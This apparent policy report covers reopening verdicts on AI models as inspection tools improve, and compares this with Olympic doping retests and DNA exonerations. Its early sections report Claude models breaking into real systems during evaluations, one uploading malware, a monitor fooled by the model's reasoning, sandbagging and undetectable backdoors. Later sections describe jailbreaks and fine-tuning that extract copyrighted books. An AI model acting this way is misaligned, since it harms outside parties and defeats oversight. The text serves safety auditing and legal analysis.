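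In those cases an auditor could have found the answer by reading the transcript. Denamganaï's second test is more worrying because only the model's internals show whether a hint in the prompt caused it to choose its answer. A simple probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Both models in these tests are much smaller than Opus 4.6, so the figures may not apply to it.

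Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, can also have blind spots. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to keep a word secret and then asked several oracles to name it. Under the conditions where the effect was clearest, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for one trained on a model hiding the same word. The information was still present inside that last oracle.

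This result may surprise an auditor who expects an oracle trained on the model under inspection to work best on that model. A certificate should therefore state which models each listed tool was trained on. Otherwise a later reviewer may mistake a tool's failure to detect a problem for evidence that the model is sound.

### Anthropic's two assessments of the same incidents

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment, Anthropic began searching its records. In 141,006 runs of hacking exercises, it found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access.

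Anthropic published its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a week after the search began. The company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test. The models had been misinformed and appeared to mistake real systems for part of the exercise, and none of them pursued a goal of its own. Anthropic criticised how far one model, Claude Mythos 5, had gone, but was reassured that the newest of the three, an internal research model, had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real.

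A month later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it was still analysing the incidents. It was also examining a separate incident reported by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so a configuration mistake could not explain what the model did.

In September Anthropic changed its verdict on the original incidents, judging that the models had been misaligned in two ways. They had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they had recklessly kept trying to finish the task when this could do harm. Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on their own statements.

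The case against Mythos 5 was the strongest. The model had uploaded malicious software to a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it from there. In its written reasoning, it treated the evidence in front of it as clearly real after only 1% of its actions. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

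Anthropic also used resampling, which restarts a model from a saved point in the transcript, often after editing what it has just seen. Shortly before Mythos 5 committed to the upload, researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead with the upload in about 45% of replays, as often as before. A plain statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using that route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

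Resampling also changed the assessment of the other two models. The research model's decision to stop had been the most encouraging finding in July, but when Anthropic replayed the moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original stop may just have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7 had looked worst in July because it carried on after recognising a real company. The September work suggested that the model thought the company had agreed to take part. It acted against the target in about 69% of replays. After researchers inserted a notice that access was forbidden, it did so in only 23%, mostly by reading pages.

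Interpretability contributed less. Mythos 5 explicitly described its surroundings as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19%), natural language autoencoders gave a sign that the model registered its surroundings as real. Anthropic considers this suggestive but inconclusive, partly because autoencoders confabulate. Anthropic placed more trust in the models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, which its researchers have the most experience interpreting.

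The company had meanwhile found a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026. The model in that case was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model had internet access, and staff found them in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

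### New tools, more time and more records

| Change between July and September | What brought it about |
|---|---|
| Anthropic no longer accepted Mythos 5's own explanation | More time, spent mainly on resampling and follow-up questions |
| The research model's decision to stop became less reassuring | More time, spent on resampling |
| Doubts arose about whether Mythos 5's statements matched its internal activity | Interpretability, though only weakly |
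| A fourth incident came to light | Records that the first search had missed |
| A wider search found no other incident as serious | Far more records |

Most of this could have been done with tools that existed in July. Anthropic had used natural language autoencoders on Opus 4.6 before that model's release, and had published the method in May. Resampling requires only the model, the transcript and computing time. The July verdict was wrong mainly because Anthropic reached it in a week, which the company says it did to disclose the incidents promptly. The case therefore supports keeping weights and transcripts, and reopening hasty verdicts, more strongly than it shows that new inspection tools are powerful.

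Mythos 5 is a better example of a tool changing a finding. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misbehaviour as severe as the later break-ins. Anthropic then built simulations of those incidents, with exercises that a model could not complete within the rules. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 22% for Opus 4.7 and 33% for its own successor, Mythos 5.1. The original testers could have run the same test on the same weights, but Anthropic learned what to test for only from the real break-ins. The result also has a weakness, because in every harmful run the model had correctly described at least part of its surroundings as fake.

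Anthropic's training records show how little the older tests could detect. Before release, the company trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises in respecting limits. The alignment tests at the time showed only a small difference between them, within the range Anthropic had previously seen between training runs. Staff preferred using the version without the exercises, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers it a mistake to have left the exercises out.

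Even an unchanged tool can produce a different result when given different records. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when its input included the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Anthropic was judging its own models both times. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, and METR may change the verdict again.

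### Flaws that no efficient test can find

A mathematical result gives reason to doubt that inspection tools will eventually be good enough to settle whether a model is safe. In 2022 the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that a dishonest developer can plant a flaw that no efficient black-box test will detect. An efficient test is one that takes a practical amount of time even for a large model. The proof relies on standard assumptions of the kind that also support digital signatures. For some simple kinds of model, the flaw stays hidden even from an inspector who has the weights.

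The theorem covers only deliberate sabotage by whoever trains the model. Accidental flaws may not be as well hidden, and those that researchers have found so far were not. Better tools can therefore still remove most of the uncertainty for a regulator who trusts the developer's honesty but not its competence. A regulator who suspects the developer needs assurance that tests cannot provide, such as control over who can alter the training data and code.

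The theorem also doesn't rule out removing a flaw without finding it. In the sandbagging game, retraining on a single correct solution to a task restored both sandbaggers' full performance on that task, although the auditors never reliably identified the sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues suggest that developers focus for now on removing possible sandbagging, but warn that a model that sandbags for reasons of its own might resist retraining. Removing a flaw protects future users, but it produces a different model and doesn't show whether the original deserved its certificate.

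### Why nobody can yet state a reversal rate

The sandbagging game is the only one of these studies in which the same auditors gave verdicts on the same models before and after receiving a better tool. Three of the five verdicts changed. The red team had designed the models to fool the auditors, so they were not a random sample. Even with a random sample of five, the 95% confidence interval for the share of verdicts that change would run from about 15% to 95%. The auditors also had more time, so the game does not show how much of the change was due to the tool. Anthropic's case has the same limitation.

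Real cases are also biased towards models that have caused trouble. Anthropic reopened its verdict because something had gone wrong, and nobody publishes the results of retesting models that haven't caused any. A count of known reversals is therefore a poor guide to how often a routine review would overturn a verdict.

A proper study would begin with a list of models that had passed their developers' tests, fixed before anyone retested them. Researchers would mix in some models with planted flaws and others that they had good reason to think sound. Separate teams of auditors, none of whom knew which models were which, would then carry out three reviews of every model:

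- the original tools for the original number of hours
- the original tools for twice as long
- the new tools for the original number of hours

Repeating the original tests matters because two competent teams may disagree even with identical tools. If this repeat changed 3% of the verdicts, doubling the hours changed 6% and the new tools changed 10%, then, measured against the repeat, the extra time would account for about 3 percentage points and the tools for about 7. The researchers would have to register their methods and thresholds in advance, so that nobody could adjust them to fit the answers. Another team would try to reproduce every flaw the auditors reported. The researchers would also count how many planted flaws each review missed and how many false alarms it raised on the sound models.

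The main difficulty is finding enough models. If the true reversal rate were 5%, measuring it to within 3 percentage points would take about 200 models, and more if many of them shared a base model and therefore its flaws. There are not that many frontier models, so the study would have to include smaller ones, whose flaws may be easier to find. Researchers could start with open-weight models without asking developers for access, but they would need developers to share the original test records. Without those records, they could only guess which tools the first testers used and for how long.

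## Court rulings that depend on what can be extracted from a model

Judges and regulators already face cases whose outcome depends on the inspection tool used. A novelist who sues an AI developer may have to prove that its model contains her book, and a data protection authority may have to decide whether a model contains somebody's address. Nobody can look this up in the weights, so the usual proof is to extract the text from the model. A later tool may therefore extract a whole novel from a model that seemed to contain nothing at an earlier trial.

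### How researchers measure memorisation

A model has memorised a text if someone could reconstruct the text from the model's weights. When a model produces a long, distinctive passage from its training data, the weights must encode that passage in some form. If the model doesn't produce the passage, the weights may not encode it, or the tester may have used the wrong prompt.

In the standard test, researchers take a passage of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), give the model the first 50 and see whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. If they have the weights, they can calculate the chance of this without generating any text. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the chance of the whole continuation is the product

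*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀.

Such products shrink quickly. Even if every correct token had a probability of 90%, the exact continuation would appear only about 0.5% of the time. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as extracted if *p* is at least 0.1%. To check for false alarms, they tested books published after the models' training had ended. In one such novel, the most likely passage, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion.

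Exact matching still misses a copy with one altered word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) includes such copies by following the model's most probable continuations and adding up the probabilities of those that nearly match. One model continued a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly 14% of the time, but counting near copies raised the figure to at least 36%. In another model, the share of Wikipedia passages that counted as extractable rose from 1.42% to 2.57%, with no change to either model's weights.

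### Books recovered from models

The 2025 study covered 200 books and 14 open-weight models. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Given only the first few words, it regenerated a nearly perfect copy of the book. On average, though, it had memorised only about 0.6% of passages in the large collection of pirated books from which the researchers drew their sample. A developer could truthfully quote that average in court while distributing a model that held almost all of a novel.

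Commercial models have safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four of them the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused until the researchers had tried 258 randomly misspelled versions of the request, and GPT-4.1 refused until they had tried 5,179. GPT-4.1 then stopped after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so its low score reflects its safeguards more than what its weights contain. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

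Further training gets past such refusals. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and two other models to expand plot summaries into full text, using Haruki Murakami's novels as examples. When prompted only with summaries, the models then reproduced long passages from books by more than 30 other authors. The new training had not included those books, so the models must already have held the text. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well, while training on artificial stories recovered very little.

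| Source | Model | Method | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues (2025) | Llama 3.1 70B | 50-token prompts | About 12.5% of *Beloved* |
| Cooper and colleagues (2025) | Llama 3.1 70B | 800-token prompts | Nearly 80% of *Beloved* |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Jailbreak and repeated requests | 95.8% of *Harry Potter* |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Repeated requests | 76.8% of *Harry Potter* |
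| Ahmed and colleagues | Grok 3 | Repeated requests | 70.3% of *Harry Potter* |
| Ahmed and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Jailbreak and repeated requests | 4.0% of *Harry Potter* |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Plot summaries only | 7.4% on average, 81 books |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o and two others | Further training, then plot summaries | Up to 85–90% of some books |

A court shouldn't compare these percentages directly. Liu and colleagues count any run of five matching words, and when they tested models on authors who weren't in the new training data, about three-quarters of the matching text came in runs of fewer than ten words. Some of those matches are ordinary English phrases. But GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, which are too long to match by chance.

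### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous information, so developers have an incentive to claim that a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained in *Opinion 28/2024* when they should accept this claim. For every person in the training data, the likelihood that someone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident, must be insignificant. The authority has to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else.

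Those means depend on cost, time, access and technology. A model might qualify as anonymous if only a company's employees can use it, but might not if the company publishes its weights. Authorities should consider both the technology available when the processing takes place and technological developments.

Suppose the developer of the clinics' model trained it on patients' messages. In 2027 the developer tries every known extraction attack and recovers nothing, and the authority accepts that the model is anonymous. In 2030 a new method recovers names and diagnoses with little effort. The developer cannot rely on its 2027 results, because the EDPB considers a passed test to be evidence of resistance only to the attacks tested. Storing and running the model are continuing activities that involve personal data from 2030 at the latest, so the developer now needs a legal basis for them, although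 it has not changed the model.

It is harder to say whether the model was already personal data in 2027. The model probably was not if nobody could reasonably have used a method that did not yet exist. But the reference to technological developments suggests that the developer should have allowed for foreseeable improvements, especially if it planned to use the model for years.

The EDPB considers that if a developer trained a model unlawfully but then made it anonymous, the breach should not affect the model's later use. If the model turns out not to be anonymous, this no longer applies, and the authority has to judge case by case how the original breach affects current use. A company that licensed the model may also have to show that it properly checked how the developer had trained it.

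### GEMA and Getty

In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights contain copies of works it was trained on, and apparently reached opposite conclusions.

GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics when prompted. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the Munich I Regional Court held that both the memorisation and the outputs infringed copyright, and that the German exception for text and data mining did not apply. The court acknowledged that a developer cannot easily remove training data from a model, but still made the developer responsible for preventing further infringement, which in practice may mean filters or retraining, as Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich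 Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains.

Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported into the country. The High Court rejected this argument. In a passage quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, the judge found that the weights were not an infringing copy and did not store one.

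The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. According to William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that making the weights was enough to make the model an infringing copy, and did not claim that the model stored its photographs. The London judge therefore did not have to choose between rival extraction results, and her finding is weak authority for a language model from which someone has recovered whole books. Getty did win a limited trade mark claim, because Stable Diffusion had generated images bearing Getty's watermark.

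Both cases went to appeal. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court. In July 2026 the lower court also ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno. *KI-Urteil* (2026) describes that judgment as not yet final. Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025 (Tobitt, 2025), and the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

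These appeals could make extraction less important. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" need not contain an actual copy, and if it wins, a British claimant might need to prove only how the developer made the model. MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question* reports that OpenAI's appeal will probably depend on whether memorisation counts as reproduction. If OpenAI wins on that point, copyright owners could still sue over what the model produces. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. The judges do not have to follow the adviser's opinion.

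American courts have so far seen little extraction evidence. In 2025, judges in cases against Anthropic and Meta held that training a model can be fair use, and Ahmed and colleagues note that neither group of plaintiffs had shown substantial extraction of their books. Better extraction tools might not have helped every plaintiff. Cooper and colleagues could extract less than 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, a plaintiff in the Meta case. They conclude that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because a model may have memorised one author's book and almost nothing of another's.

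### Putting a new method before an American court

New extraction results usually reach a US federal court through an expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling the expert must show that the testimony will probably help the court, rests on sufficient facts and applies reliable methods reliably to the case. Following *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges consider whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it is wrong, what standards govern its use and how widely specialists accept it. Some states still use the older *Frye* test, which looks mainly at general acceptance. A new tool with good published error rates might soon satisfy *Daubert*, but under *Frye* a judge could exclude it for years only because few people use it yet.

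Extraction has an advantage over most inspection tools because a judge can compare the recovered text with the book. The expert still has to show that the words did not come from the prompt or another source. For example, Microsoft's Phi 4, which had no whole copyrighted books in its training data, could reproduce parts of one of the tested books, but only famous quotations such as lines from the King James Bible. A judge cannot make this comparison if an interpretability tool reports that a model "represents" a novel without producing any of its text. If the tool also confabulates, as natural language autoencoders do, the other side's lawyer can easily challenge its reports in cross-examination.

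A party might also offer the conclusions of an AI that audits models without calling an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would require such evidence to meet Rule 702's standards if a human witness giving the same opinion would have to meet them. The text, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, exempts "basic scientific instruments". The rule would probably cover an AI's report that a model has memorised 40% of a novel, but probably not a transcript of a chatbot reciting the novel, because the claimant offers the transcript as the infringing copy rather than as an opinion.

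The rule is not in force. In May 2026 the federal judiciary's evidence committee decided not to advance it, and in June the next committee up sent it back for revision, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that a small conference on the draft is planned for autumn 2026 and that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

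Courts can admit machine evidence even if Rule 707 is delayed. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that some critics feared the rule would let in AI evidence without a human expert, and that the law professor Andrea Roth replied that the current rules already allow this. Under Rule 901, a party can authenticate a system's output by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. For an extraction transcript, that means identifying the exact model, settings and prompts.

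### Old cases and new ones

Suppose an author loses her case in 2026 because nobody can extract her novel from the model, and in 2029 a new method recovers most of it. Rule 60(b)'s one-year limit on new evidence prevents her from reopening the judgment, but she may be able to sue over any copies of the model the developer distributed after her first suit began. American courts generally bar a second lawsuit over the same events, but usually not one over later events, as the Supreme Court explained in *Lucky Brand v. Marcel Fashions* (2020).

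The developer would answer that she has already lost on whether the model contains her novel. A separate rule stops a party from arguing the same issue twice, and new evidence about an old fact is usually not enough to avoid it. She is worse off because the model hasn't changed. If the developer had retrained it, she could say that the second case concerned different facts.

Another author is not bound by her defeat. He can use the new method from the start and win a case about the same weights, while the judgment against her stands.

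A novelist who uses a new tool to extract his book from a model may still be too late to sue. American copyright claims expire after three years, though many courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. Law360's *Image Search Technology Raises New Copyright Questions* describes a similar problem with software that finds decade-old images online. Courts have to decide how diligently owners should have searched, and defendants may no longer have the records that would prove they had permission. Expecting every novelist to test every new model would be harsh, but a widely publicised extraction tool could start the three-year period even for authors who never use it.

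### Rulings that could survive better extraction

If a judge finds that a model stores no copy of the claimant's text, one successful extraction by any method would refute the finding. The judge could instead make a narrower finding, for example that the claimant's expert made 10,000 attempts on a named version of the model and recovered no passage longer than 20 words. That would remain true even if someone later recovered more. The court could then leave undecided whether the model stores a copy, so that a later claimant would not have to argue against a finding that nobody had the means to test.

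Courts could also decide how much effort should count. Cooper and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger if simple prompts produce the text, and weaker if a claimant's lawyer needs thousands of attempts. A ruling about what ordinary users can obtain would stand even if a difficult laboratory technique later extracted the text, at least until that technique became easy to use. The court should say whether it counts attempts by one user or by everyone. A passage with a 0.1% chance of appearing takes one person about 1,000 attempts on average, but if a million people each try the prompt once, about 1,000 of them will get it. Further training might also count as ordinary use, since Liu and colleagues retrained GPT-4o and Gemini through services the developers sell to customers.

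Some grounds for a decision do not depend on extraction. A claimant can rely on copies the developer made while preparing its training data, and a developer can defend itself with reliable records showing that it never used the book. Under the EDPB's opinion, if an authority cannot confirm a developer's claim that its model is anonymous from the developer's documents, it can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

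For personal data, a developer can sometimes offer a mathematical guarantee. Differential privacy adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model. Let *M* be the training method, and let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ only in one person's data. In the simplest version, for every set *S* of possible models,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*].

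Under differential privacy with ε set to 0.1, including someone's data in training can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. This limit applies to the model's weights, so it holds against every extraction method, including those not yet invented. The EDPB lists differential privacy among the safeguards that authorities should look for.

The guarantee weakens as ε rises. At ε = 8 the permitted factor is nearly 3,000, and developers are tempted to accept high values because lower ones require more noise, which makes a model less accurate. The guarantee also depends on what the developer treated as one person's data. If it covers single documents and someone's address appears in 100 of them, the limit for that person is *e*^(100ε), which is about 22,000 even at ε = 0.1.

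## Doping samples, convictions and genetic tests re-examined with better methods

Nobody yet knows how often better tools would overturn verdicts on AI models, but other fields have re-examined old evidence for decades. Olympic authorities store athletes' samples for retesting, courts reconsider convictions when forensic science changes, and hospitals reanalyse patients' genome data. These practices show what reopening a verdict can achieve and which rules it needs.

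### Olympic samples kept for ten years

The International Olympic Committee has stored samples from every Games since Athens 2004, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. The International Testing Agency (ITA), an independent body created in 2018, took over retesting them. Authorities originally had eight years to bring a case based on a stored sample. They now have ten for samples collected since 2015, and the case can finish after that deadline. The Belarusian wrestler Soslan Daurov gave a sample on 12 August 2016, and the ITA reports that arbitrators disqualified his results on 18 September 2026.

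Most of the London 2012 samples that failed retesting were caught by a test that did not exist in 2012. The body breaks steroids down into chemicals called metabolites, which leave in the urine. Athletes could stop taking a steroid early enough for the known metabolites to disappear before the Games. Chemists later identified other metabolites that stay in the urine longer. The ITA used the better test to look for substances that were already banned in 2012, so it held the athletes to the same rules as before.

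Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran the Moscow anti-doping laboratory, co-wrote its 2012 paper on the long-lasting metabolites of a common steroid. He later admitted helping Russian athletes to dope. At the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi, his team and Russian agents swapped athletes' urine for clean urine. No later drug test can find a steroid in clean urine, so investigators had to look for scratches on the bottles and implausible salt levels. Retesting stored samples is reliable only if they were kept secure from the first day. For the same reason, a developer should register a model's fingerprint at deployment.

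### What the retests found

The Beijing figures below and the number of tests in London come from the IOC (2017). The other London figures come from the ITA's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022).

| | Beijing 2008 | London 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during the Games | 4,800 | 5,000 |
| Samples chosen for retesting | 1,053 | 2,727 |
| Violations found by retesting | 65 | 73 |
| Violations per 100 samples chosen | 6.2 | 2.7 |

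After the London retests, the IOC withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. The second number is higher because disqualifying one gold medallist can move three athletes up.

The Beijing and London Games had once looked fairly clean. By the 2013 count, positive tests had fallen from 23 in Athens to 14 in Beijing and 11 in London (Wassong, 2026, *Institutionelle Entwicklungslinien der Anti-Doping-Politik des Internationalen Olympischen Komitees*). Many people took the decline as evidence that doping was under control. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if fewer models fail a test because developers have learned how to pass it.

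Kolliari-Turner, Lima and colleagues, in *Analysis of Anti-Doping Rule Violations that have impacted medal results*, counted 134 medal-winning results affected by doping violations at the Summer Games from 1968 to 2012. Authorities identified only 35 of the violations during the Games and 99 (74%) afterwards. Stored samples account for 76 of those 99. In the other 23 cases, authorities learned later that the athlete had doped before the Games. Systematic storage began in 2004, so the 74% understates what retesting can do. For Beijing and London alone, authorities identified 84 of 90 cases afterwards (93%). All these figures leave out the unknown number of medallists who doped and were never caught.

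Retesting found far fewer cases from the next Summer Games, Rio 2016. In January 2026, with retesting nearly complete, the ITA (2026) reported ten positive findings. The Rio laboratory had already used the long-term metabolite test in 2016 (ITA, 2023). Differences in which samples were retested may also explain part of the drop, but retesting finds less when the original test was almost as good as the new one. This favours reopening AI certificates when a much better inspection tool appears, rather than on a fixed timetable.

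### Why the samples are not representative

The ITA chose which London samples to retest based on sport, country and investigations. Before that, the IOC had focused on successful athletes in high-risk sports, and had ordered tests on every Russian athlete's London samples after an inquiry exposed state-backed cheating. Weightlifting and athletics account for 64 of the 73 London violations.

By November 2017 the IOC had chosen 584 London samples for retesting, which had led to 44 cases (7.5%). The remaining 2,143 added 29 (1.4%). The split is rough, because some cases were pending and five came from the Russian inquiry, but it suggests that the testers began with the most suspicious athletes. Applying the early rate to all 5,000 tests would have predicted about 375 violations.

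An AI regulator that starts with the models it doubts most needs a random sample as well to estimate how many passes are wrong.

The evidence on deterrence is mixed. Athletes had known since 2004 that authorities might retest their samples, and retesting caught two Beijing medallists within months of those Games. Kolliari-Turner and colleagues still counted 28 London medallists exposed by later retests. Nobody knows how many other athletes were discouraged from doping because samples are stored, though some critics conclude that storage deters few.

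### Medals that arrive years late

The American shot-putter Adam Nelson came second at the 2004 Athens Olympics. After a retest showed that the winner had used steroids, Nelson received the gold medal at Atlanta airport in 2013. Axios' *Doping cheats athletes of glory — and big paydays* (2017) reports his estimate that he lost $2.5 million in sponsorship and appearance fees over five years.

The American runner Alysia Montaño finished fifth in the 800 metres at the 2012 London Olympics and became the bronze medallist 14 years later, after two Russian runners were disqualified. According to NBC Sports' *Alysia Montaño upgraded to Olympic bronze medalist, 14 years after the race*, the decisive case relied on evidence from an investigation into Russian doping, not on a retested sample. She has asked to receive the medal at the 2028 Games in Los Angeles.

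The two cases show that records and witnesses can reveal what a stored sample does not, but neither kind of evidence restores what the athlete lost. The IOC now lets athletes choose a proper ceremony, but sponsors spent their money on other athletes long ago. In interviews for *Racing Clean in a Tainted World*, clean British distance runners regretted missing the moments more than losing the income.

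Retesting can also hurt people who aren't accused of anything. Usain Bolt and two teammates had to return their 2008 relay gold because a retest found a banned stimulant in the sample of the fourth runner, Nesta Carter (The Christian Science Monitor, *Usain Bolt loses gold medal 8 years after his win*). An AI developer's customers can be hurt in much the same way when its model loses its certificate.

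Critics of reallocating medals after retests say that spectators can't know who won until retesting ends, perhaps a decade later. For the 76 medals that retests affected, the announcement came an average of 6.8 years after the Games. The IOC then waits until the accused athlete has exhausted all appeals before reallocating the medal. In some events, it is hard to find a replacement medallist. Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues (2021), in *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, report that all three medallists in the men's 94-kilogram class in London failed retests, as did three others from the original top ten.

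### Correct results with innocent explanations

A more sensitive test detects smaller traces of drugs, including drugs that an athlete never meant to take. *Further Insights Into the Metabolism of LGD‐4033 in Human Urine* notes that athletes have challenged findings based only on long-term metabolites, which may come from a contaminated supplement or close contact with someone who used the drug. *Investigations Into the Urinary Metabolite Elimination Profile* warns that better sensitivity raises the risk of positive results from unintended exposure.

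Olympic rules let an athlete ask the laboratory to test a second bottle from the same sample. This guards against laboratory mistakes but not against contamination, such as from a supplement, since both bottles contain the same trace. The athlete can also offer an explanation, and arbitrators decide the case. But after eight or ten years, the athlete may no longer have the supplement or remember where it came from.

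A second team of AI evaluators can likewise rerun the same interpretability tool and confirm that a suspicious signal is present, but this doesn't show that the signal leads to harm. The developer should also have a chance to explain the result while it still has its records.

### DNA tests on old convictions

The first American DNA exonerations came in 1989. By 2020 the Innocence Project, a legal charity, had counted 375 people exonerated by DNA, who had spent an average of 14 years in prison. A prisoner's chance of getting a test often depended on whether somebody had happened to keep the evidence.

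In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the US Supreme Court upheld Larry Youngblood's conviction for assaulting a boy, although the police had failed to refrigerate the boy's clothing and the laboratory could not test it properly as a result. The Court held that losing potentially useful evidence violates a defendant's rights only if the police acted in bad faith. In 2000, a more sensitive DNA test on the degraded material cleared Youngblood. A 2004 law generally requires federal authorities to keep biological evidence while a defendant is in prison, and every state now lets at least some prisoners request DNA tests.

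Virginia has an archive of old evidence because Mary Jane Burton, who worked in the state's forensic laboratory, habitually taped leftover swabs and threads into her case files. At the time, such evidence usually went back to the police or courts, which often destroyed it. After tests on the saved samples cleared several men, the state began testing old cases systematically, whether or not the prisoner had asked. *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (Roman, Walsh and colleagues, 2012) examined 634 convictions for murder and sexual assault from this programme. The DNA results supported exoneration in about 5% of them. For sexual assault alone, the share was 8%, or 15% among cases in which testing gave a clear answer.

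Those percentages are more useful to a regulator than the 375 exonerations, because nobody chose the cases for looking doubtful. A DNA result can support exoneration without being conclusive, so the percentages don't show exactly how many of the convicted people were innocent. Virginia could estimate its error rate only because Burton had kept evidence from ordinary cases.

### When a whole method loses its credibility

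Forensic examiners used to compare hairs under a microscope and testify that a hair from a crime scene matched the defendant's. Houck and Budowle (2002), in *Correlation of Microscopic and Mitochondrial DNA Hair Comparisons*, used DNA testing to check 80 such matches and found that in nine (11%) the hairs came from different people.

After DNA cleared three men whom FBI testimony about hair evidence had helped to convict, the FBI and the Justice Department began reviewing such testimony in 2012 with the Innocence Project and a defence lawyers' association. By April 2015 they had examined 268 trials in which an examiner's testimony had supported the prosecution. In 257 of them (96%), the examiner had made statements that science could not support. Thirty-three of the defendants in those 257 trials had been sentenced to death, and nine had already been executed.

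In 96% of the trials, an examiner overstated what a hair could prove. This is not the rate of wrongful conviction, because other evidence may have justified many of the verdicts.

The Justice Department agreed not to rely on missed deadlines in federal cases and offered new DNA tests. But it could not waive deadlines in state courts, where most of the defendants had stood trial. The reviewers also needed old transcripts from local officials, and by 2015 they had received no reply in about 700 cases.

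An AI regulator could organise a review around a discredited tool in the same way. Suppose retests of archived models showed that a popular test for sandbagging misses half of the models that sandbag. If each certificate listed the tools used, the regulator could find every verdict that relied on that test. It could even warn people about models that can't be retested because their developers deleted the weights.

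### A Texas law for changed science

In 2013 Texas allowed prisoners to challenge a conviction on the grounds that the science behind it had changed. Under Article 11.073 of the state's Code of Criminal Procedure, the prisoner must have scientific evidence that a court would admit today and that they could not have produced at the trial even with reasonable diligence. The court must also find that the jury would probably not have convicted if it had heard this evidence. In deciding whether the evidence was available earlier, judges must consider whether the scientific field, the method or the expert's knowledge has changed.

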